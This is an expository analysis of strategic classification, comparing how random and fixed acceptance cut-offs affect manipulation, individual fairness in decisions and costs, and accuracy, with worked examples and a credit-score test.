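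If the decision maker can tell groups with different costs apart, it can give each its own rule. Under the best rule for people with A's costs, the chance of acceptance rises from 0 at a score of 0.45 to 100% at 0.55. For people with B's costs, it rises from 0 at 0.48 to 100% at 0.52. Braverman and Garg point out that decisions are then more efficient for the group with higher costs, whereas Milli and colleagues found that a single rule puts that group at a disadvantage. But separate rules treat people with the same score differently. At 0.48, a person would have a 30% chance in the first group and none in the second, and at 0.52 the chances would be 70% and 100%. If the metric is based on original scores, this difference violates individual fairness for any constant K.

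### How much applicants' costs must count

Efficiency gives a qualified person's cost the same weight as a wrong decision of equal size. Braverman and Garg note that Theorem 1 fails if costs have a lower weight, and another of their examples shows why. Three features are equally common. People with feature 1 are unqualified, and people with features 2 and 3 are qualified. Switching between 1 and 2 is free, while reaching 3 from either costs 0.9. The institution always accepts feature 3, never accepts feature 2, and accepts feature 1 with probability 0.1. Moving to 3 raises the chance of acceptance by 1 for people at 2, which is worth the cost, but by only 0.9 for people at 1, who stay. The institution has deliberately made qualified people at 2 prove themselves by moving to 3, and about 97% of its decisions are right.

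A rule under which no one changes their feature must treat features 1 and 2 alike, so it gets at most two thirds of decisions right. Under the first rule, every person at 2 incurs a cost of 0.9 to change their feature. If these costs count in full, both rules have an efficiency of 0.667. If the institution gives them half weight, the first rule's efficiency is 0.817 and the other's is still 0.667.

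Economists had met the same problem in other settings. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) point out in *Score-based mechanisms* that where the institution cannot use payments, insisting on unmanipulated scores can make its decisions worse, even if a direct move never costs more than a detour. In their 2026 paper, they call this loss the price of honesty and weigh it against the benefit to applicants. They prove that when costs have economies of scale, so that each further step costs no more than the last, applicants with any score are better off under the best manipulation-proof rule than under the rule that best serves the institution's own aims. The loss can be far smaller than the benefit. In the worked example, accuracy falls by only 0.0008 compared with the cut-off of 0.6, while the saving in qualified people's costs averages 0.027 over the whole population. A fixed cut-off does better only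 if the institution gives those costs less than about 3% of the weight it gives its own errors.

Manipulation can also harm people who are not applying. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite a scandal in Germany, where transplant providers manipulated the liver allocation system and organ donations then fell by 20% to 40%. They prove that if the combined weight on such harm and on applicants' welfare is large enough, the best rule is manipulation-proof.

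The result also depends on how costs grow with the size of the change. Suppose a rise of r costs 100r² instead of 10r. A rise of 0.1 still costs 1, but the first small steps cost almost nothing. People would then gain from a small step wherever the acceptance probability slopes upward, so a rule under which the chance never falls can leave everyone in place only by giving everyone the same chance. Such a rule has an accuracy of 0.5, whereas a fixed cut-off of 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.75 and an efficiency of 0.73. Theorem 1 does not cover these costs, because one large step costs more than several small ones that add up to it. Perez-Richet and Skreta give the example of memorising answers to increasingly difficult test problems, where each further gain costs more than the last.

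Braverman and Garg restrict their paper to a single feature. No step in the proof of Theorem 1 above depends on ordering people along one line, so this restriction limits the theorem less than it seems. With several features, though, it is harder to know what every possible move costs, and the rule has to respect all of those costs at once.

### Cheap to imitate does not mean similar

The cost limit has the same form as individual fairness, so one could treat it as a fairness condition in its own right. Perez-Richet and Skreta mention Ricardo Alonso's suggestion that the cost can be read as a bound on the inequality between two people. The suggestion has some merit, since people who are unwilling to cheat lose nothing by refusing under such a rule. The distance also comes from facts about costs and doesn't require agreement on who deserves what.

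However, the cost of imitating someone can be low even for people who differ from them in every way that matters. In the two-feature example, everyone with feature 1 is unqualified, yet they get in half the time because imitating a qualified person costs 0.5. If the cost fell to 0.1, a rule that always accepts feature 2 would have to accept people with feature 1 90% of the time. The institution would in effect be accepting them to keep them from cheating. That may be sensible, but it would be odd to say that they had become more similar to the qualified applicants when their qualifications had not changed.

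The opposite error, allowing an unfair rule, is more serious. People cannot change where they were born, so the cost of changing birthplace is infinite and the condition sets no limit on how differently an institution may treat people born in different places. A rule that rejected everyone born in one town would give nobody a reason to manipulate. The 2011 condition would forbid this rule, because a similarity metric would put two applicants who differ only in birthplace close together.

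Penalties can also stop manipulation without making the treatment of similar people any more alike. Suppose any change carries a fixed penalty of 0.3, such as an expected fine, plus a cost of 10 per unit. The acceptance probability can then jump by 0.3 at one point without giving anyone a reason to manipulate. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that for costs like these, the best rule puts the jump exactly where applicants start to be worth accepting. In the worked example, the people at 0.499 and 0.501 would have acceptance probabilities of 0.34 and 0.66. With a penalty of 1 or more, a fixed cut-off at 0.5 gives no one a reason to manipulate, but these two people again get opposite decisions.

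An institution can impose the cost limit and a similarity metric together, so that similar people get similar probabilities and no one has a reason to manipulate their features. Both set upper limits on the same differences in probability, so the lower limit applies to each pair. A rule that treats everyone the same always satisfies both.

### The temptation to drop the random rule

When a rule leaves everyone in place, the institution sees people's original features and could use them to make better decisions than the rule allows. In the two-feature example, the institution promised to accept half of the people with feature 1. Once they have stayed put, it knows that all of them are unqualified, and rejecting them would raise its accuracy from 0.75 to 1. But if people expect this, they move to feature 2 and accuracy falls to 0.5. In the worked example, switching to a cut-off of 0.5 at the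 last moment would gain only 0.0008, but if applicants expected the switch, everyone from 0.4 upward would get in.

Theorem 2 states the problem in general. If a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the institution can always do better by applying some other rule once people have responded to the random one. Suppose it could not. Then wherever the random rule accepts people with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the people who end up with those features must be equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, because otherwise accepting or rejecting all of them would be more accurate. The random decisions therefore add nothing to accuracy. Braverman and Garg show that replacing every such probability with 0 gives a fixed rule that is at least as accurate, which contradicts the assumption that the random rule was more accurate than every fixed one.

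The benefit of randomness thus depends on a commitment that the institution has a reason to break. The law may also prevent randomising, for example if applicants with identical features must get identical decisions. Where many institutions decide about the same people, each has little influence on how applicants behave, and so little reason to randomise for the sake of the others. Even if they all randomise, they have to coordinate their rules. Suppose two colleges independently draw cut-offs from between 0.45 and 0.55, and a place at either is worth 1. An applicant at 0.45 has no chance at either college. Moving to 0.50 costs 0.50 and gives an even chance at each, so a 75% chance of at least one place, and the applicant again has a reason to manipulate.

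Braverman and Garg therefore suggest adding noise to the features and using a fixed rule. Suppose the institution sees each score with a random error, spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepts everyone whose noisy score is at least 0.5. A person's chance of acceptance then rises from 0 at an original score of 0.45 to 1 at 0.55, exactly as under the random cut-off, so nobody has a reason to move. But the institution now has no reason to change its rule either, because a cut-off of 0.5 is the best use of the noisy scores it has. Braverman and Garg think it is easier for an institution to commit to collecting less information than to commit to ignoring information it already has.

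Noise can also even out errors between groups. Braverman and Garg study two equally qualified groups with different costs and bell-shaped score distributions. Under the most accurate single cut-off, the smaller group gets less accurate decisions whether its costs are higher or lower, provided the two groups' costs are not too far apart. With enough noise, nobody in either group changes their features, and decisions are equally accurate for both groups and, in some cases, more accurate overall. These results require that people cannot control the noise, as a student partly can by retaking a test and submitting only the best result.

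## Limits on how fast expected decisions and costs may vary

Braverman and Garg prevent manipulation by keeping the chance of acceptance from rising faster than the cost of changing features. Zuo and Khalili, in a 2025 NeurIPS paper, let people change their features but require that those who start with similar features end up with similar chances of acceptance and similar expected costs. No fixed cut-off meets either requirement, but a random cut-off meets both if its distribution is spread out enough.

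### The two conditions

A person with original features x has an expected decision q(x), the probability of getting in after responding to the rule, and an expected cost w(x), the average amount spent on responding. Zuo and Khalili require that, for every two people with original features x₁ and x₂,

|q(x₁) − q(x₂)| ≤ M_p · ‖x₁ − x₂‖, and

|w(x₁) − w(x₂)| ≤ M_c · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between features. Someone has to choose the constants M_p and M_c in advance, and smaller constants set stricter limits. If the score is the only feature and M_p is 5, two people whose scores are 0.01 apart may have chances that differ by at most 5 percentage points.

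The condition on decisions has the same form as the 2011 condition of Dwork and colleagues, but it uses a geometric distance where they wanted a metric that people had judged suitable for the task. Geometric distance is easy to compute, but it weakens the condition. Euclidean distance depends on units, so a bank that records income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes every income gap 1,000 times larger, and the same M_p then permits far greater differences in treatment. Irrelevant features also add distance. In a test on credit data, Zuo and Khalili use two features, credit score and race. If the data code race as 0 or 1, two applicants with the same score but different races are at distance 1, and an M_p of 1 would allow a rule to accept one and reject the other. A single cut-off on the score would treat them alike, but the condition doesn't require this. A task-specific metric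 could require it by putting them at distance zero.

### What the model assumes

A person may have any number of features, but only the score l(x) affects who gets in and what a change costs. The score is continuous and ranks people by their chance of being qualified. Milli and colleagues made a similar assumption, but in their model the cost of raising the score may depend on the starting score. Zuo and Khalili assume it depends only on the size of the increase, so going from 0.3 to 0.4 costs as much as going from 0.8 to 0.9. They warn that their method may fail when this is untrue, for example if one applicant can raise a score by retaking a test and another only by earning more.

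A rise of r has cost g(r), and a constant λ converts costs into units of the value of acceptance. A person is willing to make a rise of r as long as λ · g(r) is at most 1, so the manipulation range m satisfies g(m) = 1/λ. In the running example, g(r) = 10r and λ = 1, which gives m = 0.1.

The basic theory of Zuo and Khalili uses the same functions and constants for everybody, so it excludes differences in cost between people. Milli and colleagues consider equal costs unlikely in practice. One of their examples is the rule at many universities that lets parents of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year. The gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure widened after universities adopted the rule. The suggested reason is that women still did more of the childcare, so the extra year gave men more time for research.

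They also assume that people respond to the cut-off after the institution draws it. The quantities q and w average people's responses over all possible cut-offs. In Braverman and Garg's model, people respond before the draw, which changes the results considerably.

Finally, the theorems cover only cut-offs between the lowest possible score plus m and the highest possible score. Below this range everyone can get in, so the rule no longer distinguishes between people. In the running example, this range is 0.1 to 1.

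### Why every fixed cut-off fails

Under a fixed cut-off t, the decision jumps from 0 to 1 at an original score of t − m, and the cost people incur jumps from 0 to 1/λ.

Theorem 4.1 states that some pair of people then violates the condition on decisions, however large M_p is. Theorem 3.1 states the same for costs and M_c. Both theorems assume that the score is *reverse Lipschitz*, which means that for some positive number L and every pair of people

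|l(x₁) − l(x₂)| ≥ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

In other words, people whose features are far apart must also have scores that are far apart. The proof compares a person whose score is t − m with another whose score is lower by a small amount ε. By the assumption, their features are at most ε/L apart. Their decisions differ by 1, which exceeds M_p times the distance between their features when ε < L/M_p. Their costs differ by 1/λ, which exceeds M_c times that distance when ε < L/(λ · M_c).

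Raising the cost of manipulation moves the jump but does not shrink it. If raising a score in the running example cost 20 per unit instead of 10, the jump would occur at 0.55. A person with that score would still incur a cost of 1 to be accepted, because people will accept any cost up to the value of acceptance.

The reverse Lipschitz assumption is unproblematic for a single score, but it cannot hold for all pairs if two or more features vary continuously. On a graph with income on one axis and savings on the other, a circle of possible combinations has a point where the score is lowest and a point where it is highest. Two arcs connect these points, and since the score is continuous, it takes every value in between on each arc. Two different combinations of income and savings must therefore have the same score. (If the lowest and highest scores are equal, all the combinations on the circle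 have the same score.) For such a pair, the left side of the inequality is zero and the right side is positive. This happens, for example, when one applicant's greater savings make up for a lower income. The credit test also violates the assumption, since two people of different races can have the same credit score.

The conclusions also hold under the weaker assumption that the score is continuous and the space of possible features is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces. If one person stays out and another gets in, and the first person's features are changed gradually into the second's, the score changes without gaps, so it reaches t − m at some first point. A person with the features at that point gets in at a cost of 1/λ. People with the features just before it stay out and incur no cost, and some of them are arbitrarily close to that person. No constant is large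 enough for all such pairs. Such close pairs must exist even if a connected space offers no gradual route between two people, because otherwise those who get in and those who stay out would form two separate pieces.

This argument also applies to the credit test. Its feature space is one line of scores for each race, and each line contains people on both sides of the jump.

If features change only in steps, a fixed cut-off can satisfy both conditions. When whole-number scores from 0 to 100 are rescaled to between 0 and 1, different scores are at least 0.01 apart, so the running example's fixed cut-off meets both conditions with constants of 100. Any finite list of applicants also has a smallest gap between different scores, so in practice the question is how small a constant a rule can achieve.

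### How a random cut-off meets both conditions

If the institution draws the cut-off from a density p(t), the probability that the cut-off falls between two values is the area under p between them. Zuo and Khalili prove that limiting the height of p is enough to satisfy both conditions. The table lists the constants in their bounds, with values for the running example when M_p and M_c are both 5.

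| Constant | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | weight that converts cost into units of the value of acceptance | 1 |
| m | manipulation range | 0.1 |
| C_l | fastest change in score per unit of distance between features | 1 |
| C_g | highest cost per unit of score for any small step within the manipulation range | 10 |
| L_p | highest density that the theorem on decisions allows | 5 |
| L_c | highest density that the theorem on costs allows | 5 |

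For decisions, Theorem 4.2 gives the bound

L_p = M_p / C_l.

A person gets in whenever the cut-off is at most l(x) + m. The expected decisions of two people therefore differ by the probability that the cut-off falls between l(x₁) + m and l(x₂) + m. This probability is an area whose width is the gap between the two scores and whose height is at most L_p, so

|q(x₁) − q(x₂)| ≤ L_p · |l(x₁) − l(x₂)| ≤ L_p · C_l · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ = M_p · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

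The second inequality uses C_l along the straight line between the two people's features, so every point on that line must also be a possible set of features.

The bound for costs, in Theorem 3.2, is

L_c = min{ λ · M_c / C_l , M_c / (C_l · C_g · m) }.

A person with score s pays g(t − s) if the cut-off t lies between s and s + m, and otherwise pays nothing. The expected cost is therefore

w = ∫ g(t − s) · p(t) dt, with t running from s to s + m,

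and its rate of change as s rises is

(1/λ) · p(s + m) − ∫ g′(t − s) · p(t) dt, over the same range.

The two terms correspond to two effects of starting slightly higher. First, some cut-offs that were just out of reach come within reach, and meeting each one costs the full 1/λ. Second, every cut-off that was already within reach costs less to meet. The person also clears a few cut-offs without having to move, but these had cost almost nothing to meet, so they do not affect the rate.

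Neither term is negative, so their difference cannot exceed the larger of the two. The first is at most L_c/λ. The second is at most C_g · m · L_c, because the slope g′ never exceeds C_g and the range has length m. Multiplying by C_l converts these rates per unit of score into rates per unit of distance, and the two parts of the minimum keep both at or below M_c. A density with sudden steps, such as a uniform one, adds kinks to the expected cost but does not affect the result.

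The second part of the minimum is unnecessary. The slope g′ integrates to g(m) = 1/λ over the manipulation range, so if the density is at most L_c, the second term of the rate is also at most L_c/λ, whatever the shape of the cost function. A density of at most λ · M_c/C_l is then enough for the condition on costs. With linear costs, the two parts of the minimum are equal. If a rise of r costs 100r² instead, the manipulation range is still 0.1, but C_g is now 20. The published bound is then half of what the condition permits, and an institution that relied on it would have to spread its cut-off over twice the range.

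To satisfy both conditions, the institution keeps the density below the smaller of the two bounds. But it cannot make the bounds as strict as it likes. In the running example, the permitted cut-offs cover a range of 0.9 and the total area under the density is 1, so the density must be at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, somewhere. When the score is the only feature, the expected decision at s rises at the rate p(s + m), so no random cut-off in this range can satisfy the condition with M_p below 1.11. To achieve a lower M_p, the institution would sometimes have to accept everyone or no one.

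### The running example with a random cut-off

Suppose the institution draws the cut-off uniformly between 0.5 and 0.7, so the density is 5. Nobody below 0.4 can reach the lowest cut-off, and everybody at 0.6 or above can reach the highest. For s between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected decision is 5(s − 0.4), which has a slope of 5.

The expected cost rises from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 0.25 at 0.5, stays there up to 0.6 and falls back to 0 at 0.7. It is flat in the middle because anyone who starts between 0.5 and 0.6 has a 50% chance of facing a cut-off at most 0.1 above their score. Reaching such a cut-off costs 0.5 on average, so the expected cost is half of that, or 0.25. For a score s, the expected cost is 25 · (0.01 − (0.5 − s)²) on the way up and 25 · (0.7 − s)² on the way down. It changes fastest just above 0.4 and just above 0.6, at a rate of 5 per unit of score. Both conditions therefore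 hold with constants of 5 and with no smaller ones.

| Original score | Expected decision, random | Expected cost, random | Net payoff, random | Decision, fixed at 0.6 | Cost, fixed at 0.6 | Net payoff, fixed at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
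| 0.60 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 got opposite decisions under the fixed cut-off but now have chances of 49.5% and 50.5%. Each can expect to spend about 0.25, whereas before one spent nothing and the other spent 0.99.

If scores are evenly spread, the random cut-off does not reduce total spending. Under both rules, average spending across the population is 0.05 and half the population is accepted. Randomising spreads the same expense over more people. The highest expected cost falls from 1 to 0.25, but people between 0.4 and 0.5 and between 0.6 and 0.7, who used to spend nothing, now spend something. Net payoff moves from those above 0.55 to those below. The applicant at 0.60, who is more likely to be qualified than the people who gain, loses a quarter of the value of acceptance.

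### What each condition is meant to prevent

Zuo and Khalili justify the condition on decisions by the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, and add that strategic behaviour amplifies disparities near the cut-off. In their model, however, responses move the jump in decisions without making it larger, and they also introduce a jump in cost. The case for the condition on decisions is therefore much the same as in 2011.

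For the condition on costs, they describe two people with similar qualifications who face different costs for the same decision because one of them starts just below the cut-off. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give a more general reason to treat costs separately. They show that unfair recourse does not imply unfair predictions, or vice versa, whereas earlier research on recourse had mostly taken differences in cost as a sign of unfair predictions.

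The case that Zuo and Khalili describe is a real concern, but a fixed cut-off fails their condition in a different case. Costs are tiny just below the published cut-off, where the applicant at 0.599 pays 0.01 and the one at 0.601 pays nothing. Among people who get in, the cost falls by 10 for each unit of score, so any two people with the same decision satisfy the condition with M_c = 10. Only pairs with opposite decisions violate it for every constant, and in those pairs the person who pays is admitted. To address Zuo and Khalili's example, a regulator would need a constant below 10 or a separate condition for people who receive the same decision.

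When the score is the only feature, the condition on costs often adds nothing to the condition on decisions. A rule that satisfies the condition on decisions must have a density of at most M_p, so the expected cost changes by at most M_p/λ per unit of score. The condition on costs adds a constraint only if M_c is smaller than M_p/λ.

Similar costs, however, do not guarantee similar decisions. In the running example, everyone between 0.5 and 0.6 has an expected cost of 0.25, but their chances of acceptance range from 50% to 100%. Applicants at 0.3 and 0.8 both have a cost of zero, the first because acceptance is out of reach and the second because it is certain. The individual burden defined by Milli and colleagues also counts the cost of changes people choose not to make, so under a cut-off of 0.6 it is 3 for the first applicant and 0 for the second. But this burden changes by at most 10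 per unit of score, so a fixed cut-off would satisfy a condition on burdens with a constant of 10.

### Why net payoff has no jump

Zuo and Khalili place no condition on net payoff, but its behavior follows from their formulas. The calculation below uses those formulas and is not one of their theorems.

In units of the value of acceptance, a person's net payoff is the decision minus λ times the cost. Under a fixed cut-off, the decision rises by 1 at t − m and the cost rises by 1/λ, so the two jumps cancel in the net payoff. Net payoff never rises faster than λ · C_g per unit of score, which is 10 in the running example.

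The same cancellation occurs with a random cut-off. As the score s rises, the expected decision changes at the rate p(s + m). By the formula in the proof of Theorem 3.2, λ times the expected cost changes at the rate p(s + m) minus λ · ∫ g′(t − s) · p(t) dt. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves

rate of change of net payoff = λ · ∫ g′(t − s) · p(t) dt, with t running from s to s + m.

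The term p(s + m) has dropped out. It is what produces the jumps in decisions and costs, because it grows without limit as the institution concentrates the cut-off on a single value. With linear costs, what remains is the cost per unit multiplied by the probability that the cut-off lies above the person but within reach. That probability is one half for people between 0.5 and 0.6 under the uniform cut-off, which gives a slope of 5. It can never exceed 1, so the slope never exceeds 10, whatever distribution the institution uses. (The proof of Theorem 1 by Braverman and Garg contains the general reason, which is that the best net payoff never rises faster than the cost of moving.)

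The utility function in the paper by Zuo and Khalili is net payoff minus the decision a person would have received without responding. The subtraction doesn't change the best response, but it means the function measures how much a person gains by responding rather than how well off they end up. Under the fixed cut-off, the applicant at 0.599 gains 0.99 by responding, and the applicant at 0.600 gains nothing because acceptance was already certain. A comparison of how people fare should therefore use net payoff.

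### Whether smooth net payoff is enough

If net payoff includes everything that matters to the applicants, the fixed cut-off is hardly unfair to the applicant at 0.499, who ends up only 0.01 worse off than the one at 0.501.

Research on people with different preferences supports judging a rule by how well off it leaves them. In *Preference-Informed Fairness*, Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) consider a university that assigns interview slots at a careers fair to three equally qualified students, each of whom prefers a different employer. The 2011 condition requires the university to give all three similar chances with each employer, so it cannot give every student their favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore relax the condition. For any two people i and j, they require only that i likes their own treatment at least as much as some alternative close enough to j's treatment to satisfy the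 2011 condition. They prove that the highest total welfare under the relaxed condition can exceed the highest under the original by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of people or of outcomes.

Kim and colleagues do not consider manipulation costs, but one can extend their test by treating a decision and its cost as a package. The applicant at 0.501 is certain of acceptance at a cost of 0.99. A 99% chance of acceptance at the same cost would be worth nothing to the applicant at 0.499, the same as rejection at no cost. That chance is only 0.01 lower than that of the applicant at 0.501, so the pair passes the extended test if the metric puts the two at least 0.01 apart, which is five times the gap between their scores.

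They also explain why one should not impose the stronger requirement of *envy-freeness*, under which nobody prefers another person's treatment to their own. A student may envy someone with much higher grades who got an interview, but that does not make the assignment unfair. Similarly, the applicant at 0.3 would rather be in the position of the applicant at 0.8, who gets in without spending anything. A limit on how fast net payoff changes permits this difference because the two applicants are far apart.

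One objection is that smooth net payoff does not distinguish between rules. If everyone has the same costs, every distribution of cut-offs satisfies a limit of 10 in the running example, including a fixed cut-off set anywhere. A stricter limit would rule some of them out. With a limit of 5, no interval of length 0.1 may contain the cut-off with a probability above one half, which excludes every fixed cut-off in the permitted range but allows the uniform distribution. It also allows an institution to toss a coin between cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.7. An applicant at 0.599 then has a 50% chance of acceptance and an expected cost of zero, while an applicant at 0.600 is certain of acceptance and has an expected cost of 0.5. Their net payoffs are equal despite their different chances of acceptance, so even a strict limit on net payoff cannot replace a limit on decisions.

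A more serious problem is that the jumps cancel only if people stop paying because acceptance is no longer worth the cost. Many stop because they have run out of money or time. Suppose acceptance is worth 3 to everyone and nobody can spend more than 1. The applicant at 0.501 still gets in at a cost of 0.99, but now has a net payoff of 2.01. The applicant at 0.499 would willingly pay the 1.01 that acceptance requires but can't, and so gets nothing. Net payoff therefore jumps by 2 at a score of 0.5.

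The value of acceptance may also differ from what people's behaviour suggests. Milli and colleagues point out that a loan can do lasting harm to a borrower who later defaults. People may also make mistakes in how they respond. An applicant who starts at 0.501, misjudges the cut-off and stops at 0.59 incurs a cost of 0.89 and is still rejected.

These objections count more against the condition on costs than against the other original condition, because the net payoff calculation already accounts for the jump in costs that makes a fixed cut-off violate that condition. It is hard to say who could complain about the jump, since the applicant at 0.501 chose to spend more and ended up slightly better off, and the applicant at 0.499 spent nothing. Ben-David and colleagues ask that a notion of individual fairness show which person a rule treats worse, and judged by costs, that person would be the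 applicant who got in.

The condition on decisions does not depend on what acceptance is worth. The proof of Theorem 4.2 uses only the fact that everyone can reach cut-offs up to the same distance above their original score. That distance can come from a comparison of costs and benefits, a spending limit or a shared misjudgement, and the bound M_p/C_l does not contain λ, m or the cost function. An institution can therefore guarantee similar chances to people with similar features without knowing what manipulation costs, as long as it costs everyone the same. A guarantee about net payoff would require knowing both the costs and the value people place on acceptance.

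## Choosing the random cut-off, with tests on credit and law school data

Even with a cap on the density, the institution can choose where its cut-offs lie. In the running example with a cap of 5, it could draw the cut-off uniformly between 0.5 and 0.7 or between 0.2 and 0.4. Both distributions meet the two fairness conditions, but the first leads to wrong decisions for about 25% of people and the second for about 34%. Zuo and Khalili look for the distribution with the lowest error rate under the cap and test their method on credit scores and law school records.

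### The error rate of each cut-off

Under a cut-off t, everyone with an original score of at least t − m gets in. The institution wrongly rejects the qualified people below that score and wrongly accepts the unqualified people above it. If p_L is the density of original scores, the error rate is

e(t) = ∫ Pr(qualified | l) · p_L(l) dl, from the lowest score to t − m,

plus ∫ Pr(unqualified | l) · p_L(l) dl, from t − m to the highest score.

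In the running example, with scores evenly spread and equal to the chance of being qualified, this comes to

e(t) = 0.25 + (t − 0.6)².

The expected error of a random cut-off is the average of e(t), weighted by the density p(t). Finding the best density is hard if p can have any shape, so Zuo and Khalili divide the permitted range into K bins of equal width w and keep the density constant within each. Let p_k be the density in bin k and A_k the integral of e(t) over that bin. The problem is then to

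minimise Σ A_k · p_k,

subject to w · Σ p_k = 1 and 0 ≤ p_k ≤ L for every bin,

where L is the cap that the fairness conditions require. The institution estimates the numbers A_k from data beforehand, so this is a linear program. It is much smaller than the program of Dwork and colleagues, which needs constraints for every pair of people, because the cap already takes care of all the pairs.

To apply the solution, the institution picks bin k with probability w · p_k and then draws a cut-off uniformly from that bin.

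### Four bins by hand

In the running example, the permitted cut-offs run from 0.1 to 1, so four bins are each 0.225 wide. With a cap of 2, no bin can have a probability above 2 × 0.225 = 0.45.

| Bin | Average error | Probability | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 to 0.325 | 0.404 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.325 to 0.550 | 0.281 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.550 to 0.775 | 0.258 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.775 to 1.000 | 0.337 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

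The solution assigns as much probability as the cap allows to the bin with the lowest average error, then does the same for the next lowest, and puts the remaining 0.10 in the third. No other solution has a lower error, because moving probability from a worse bin to a better one that still has room would reduce the error. The expected error here is 0.276, compared with 0.250 for the best fixed cut-off.

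An institution can therefore solve the program by sorting the bins. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) use the same greedy method to decide which score bins to accept. They trace the method to a 1957 paper by Dantzig.

If the estimates are exact, the full bins lie next to each other. Raising the cut-off reduces errors as long as the people it excludes are more likely to be unqualified than qualified. Since the chance of being qualified rises with the score, the error rate first falls and then rises as the cut-off increases. With very narrow bins, the best density is flat at the cap over a range of width 1/L around the best fixed cut-off, unless that range would extend beyond the permitted cut-offs.

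| Cap on the density | Best range of cut-offs | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 only | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.253 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.271 |
| 1.25 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.303 |
| 1.11 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.320 |

A loose cap raises the error rate only slightly, because the error rate hardly changes near its minimum. Halving the cap quadruples this increase, so the error rate climbs quickly as the cap gets stricter.

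The program counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, which many lenders would not. According to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), people at the common American credit cut-off of 620 have an 82% chance of not defaulting on any of their accounts. Lenders who use this cut-off turn away many people who would probably repay. An institution that considers wrong acceptances worse than wrong rejections can give them more weight in e(t), and the program stays linear.

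### Equal acceptance rates for two groups

Zuo and Khalili extend the program to statistical parity by giving each group its own distribution of cut-offs. Groups may also differ in their scores and manipulation costs. A group's expected acceptance rate is a weighted sum of its densities, so requiring equal rates adds one linear constraint for each pair of groups. The program minimises the average error, weighted by group size. Sometimes no distributions under the cap achieve exact parity, so they also let the rates differ by up to a tolerance Ω. They note that small changes to the constraint would cover equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among qualified people, and equalised odds, which also compares them among unqualified people.

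Suppose two equally large groups face the same costs as in the running example, and the score is the chance of being qualified. Scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. If both groups face a cut-off drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 0.7, 50% of A and 37.5% of B get in. With a cap of 5 and exact parity, the best solution is to draw A's cut-off between 0.556 and 0.756 and B's between 0.444 and 0.644. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 44.4%, and the error rate rises by only about a third of a percentage point. If A were nine times as large as B, the best solution would be to raise A's cut-offs by just 0.01 and lower B's by 0.09, because changes in the smaller group cause fewer errors.

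People with middling scores are the most affected. A member of A who starts at 0.55 has a 47% chance of acceptance under the solution for equal groups, while a member of B with the same score is certain to get in. The program caps differences between members of the same group, but not between members of different groups.

### The credit test

The credit data come from the sample that Milli and colleagues used, which contains 2003 scores from the credit bureau TransUnion on a scale of 0 to 100. In the original data, a person counts as defaulting if they fall at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Zuo and Khalili generated 5,000 artificial people from the distributions for black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, each with a credit score and a race. Raising a score by r reduces a person's payoff by 100r², while acceptance adds 1. Zuo and Khalili used 60% of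 the people for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and divided the range of cut-offs into 200 bins.

They measure accuracy with the F1 score. For acceptances, this is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted people who are qualified and the share of qualified people who are accepted. The macro average is the mean of this score and the corresponding score for rejections. They use it to tune their fixed cut-offs and apparently also to report results. They measure individual unfairness by dividing the difference between two people's expected decisions by the distance between their features, then taking the largest ratio over all pairs in the data. They repeat this with expected costs. The figures are averages over several random splits and samples.

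| Credit data | Fixed cut-off | Cap 1 | Cap 0.5 | Cap 0.25 | Cap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.975 |
| Worst ratio, decisions | 4.421 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| Worst ratio, costs | 3.412 | 0.866 | 0.450 | 0.227 | 0.090 |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.352 | 0.355 |

The worst ratio for decisions equals the cap in every random run, as the theory predicts when the score is a feature. The ratios for costs are slightly below the cap, which fits the tighter bound from the proof of Theorem 3.2.

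The fixed cut-off's ratio of 4.421 depends on the sample. It comes from the closest pair with opposite decisions, whose scores are about 0.23 points apart. A larger sample would tend to contain closer pairs and so give a higher ratio, and with continuous scores the rule's true ratio has no upper limit. The reduction from 4.421 to 0.100 therefore doesn't measure how much fairer the random rule is, although the 0.100 is a limit that would hold in a sample of any size.

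The test also involves very little strategic behaviour. Under the assumed costs, raising a score by 0.1 points costs as much as acceptance is worth, so the manipulation range is a thousandth of the scale. A cap of 0.1 requires spreading the cut-off over at least 10 points, a hundred times as far as anyone can move. Milli and colleagues give 58 as a typical cut-off for the best interest rates. A lender spreading its cut-off evenly around 58 would draw it from between 53 and 63, and applicants' responses would shift the effective cut-off by a tenth of a point. The result mainly shows that a random cut-off can be accurate when people hardly respond.

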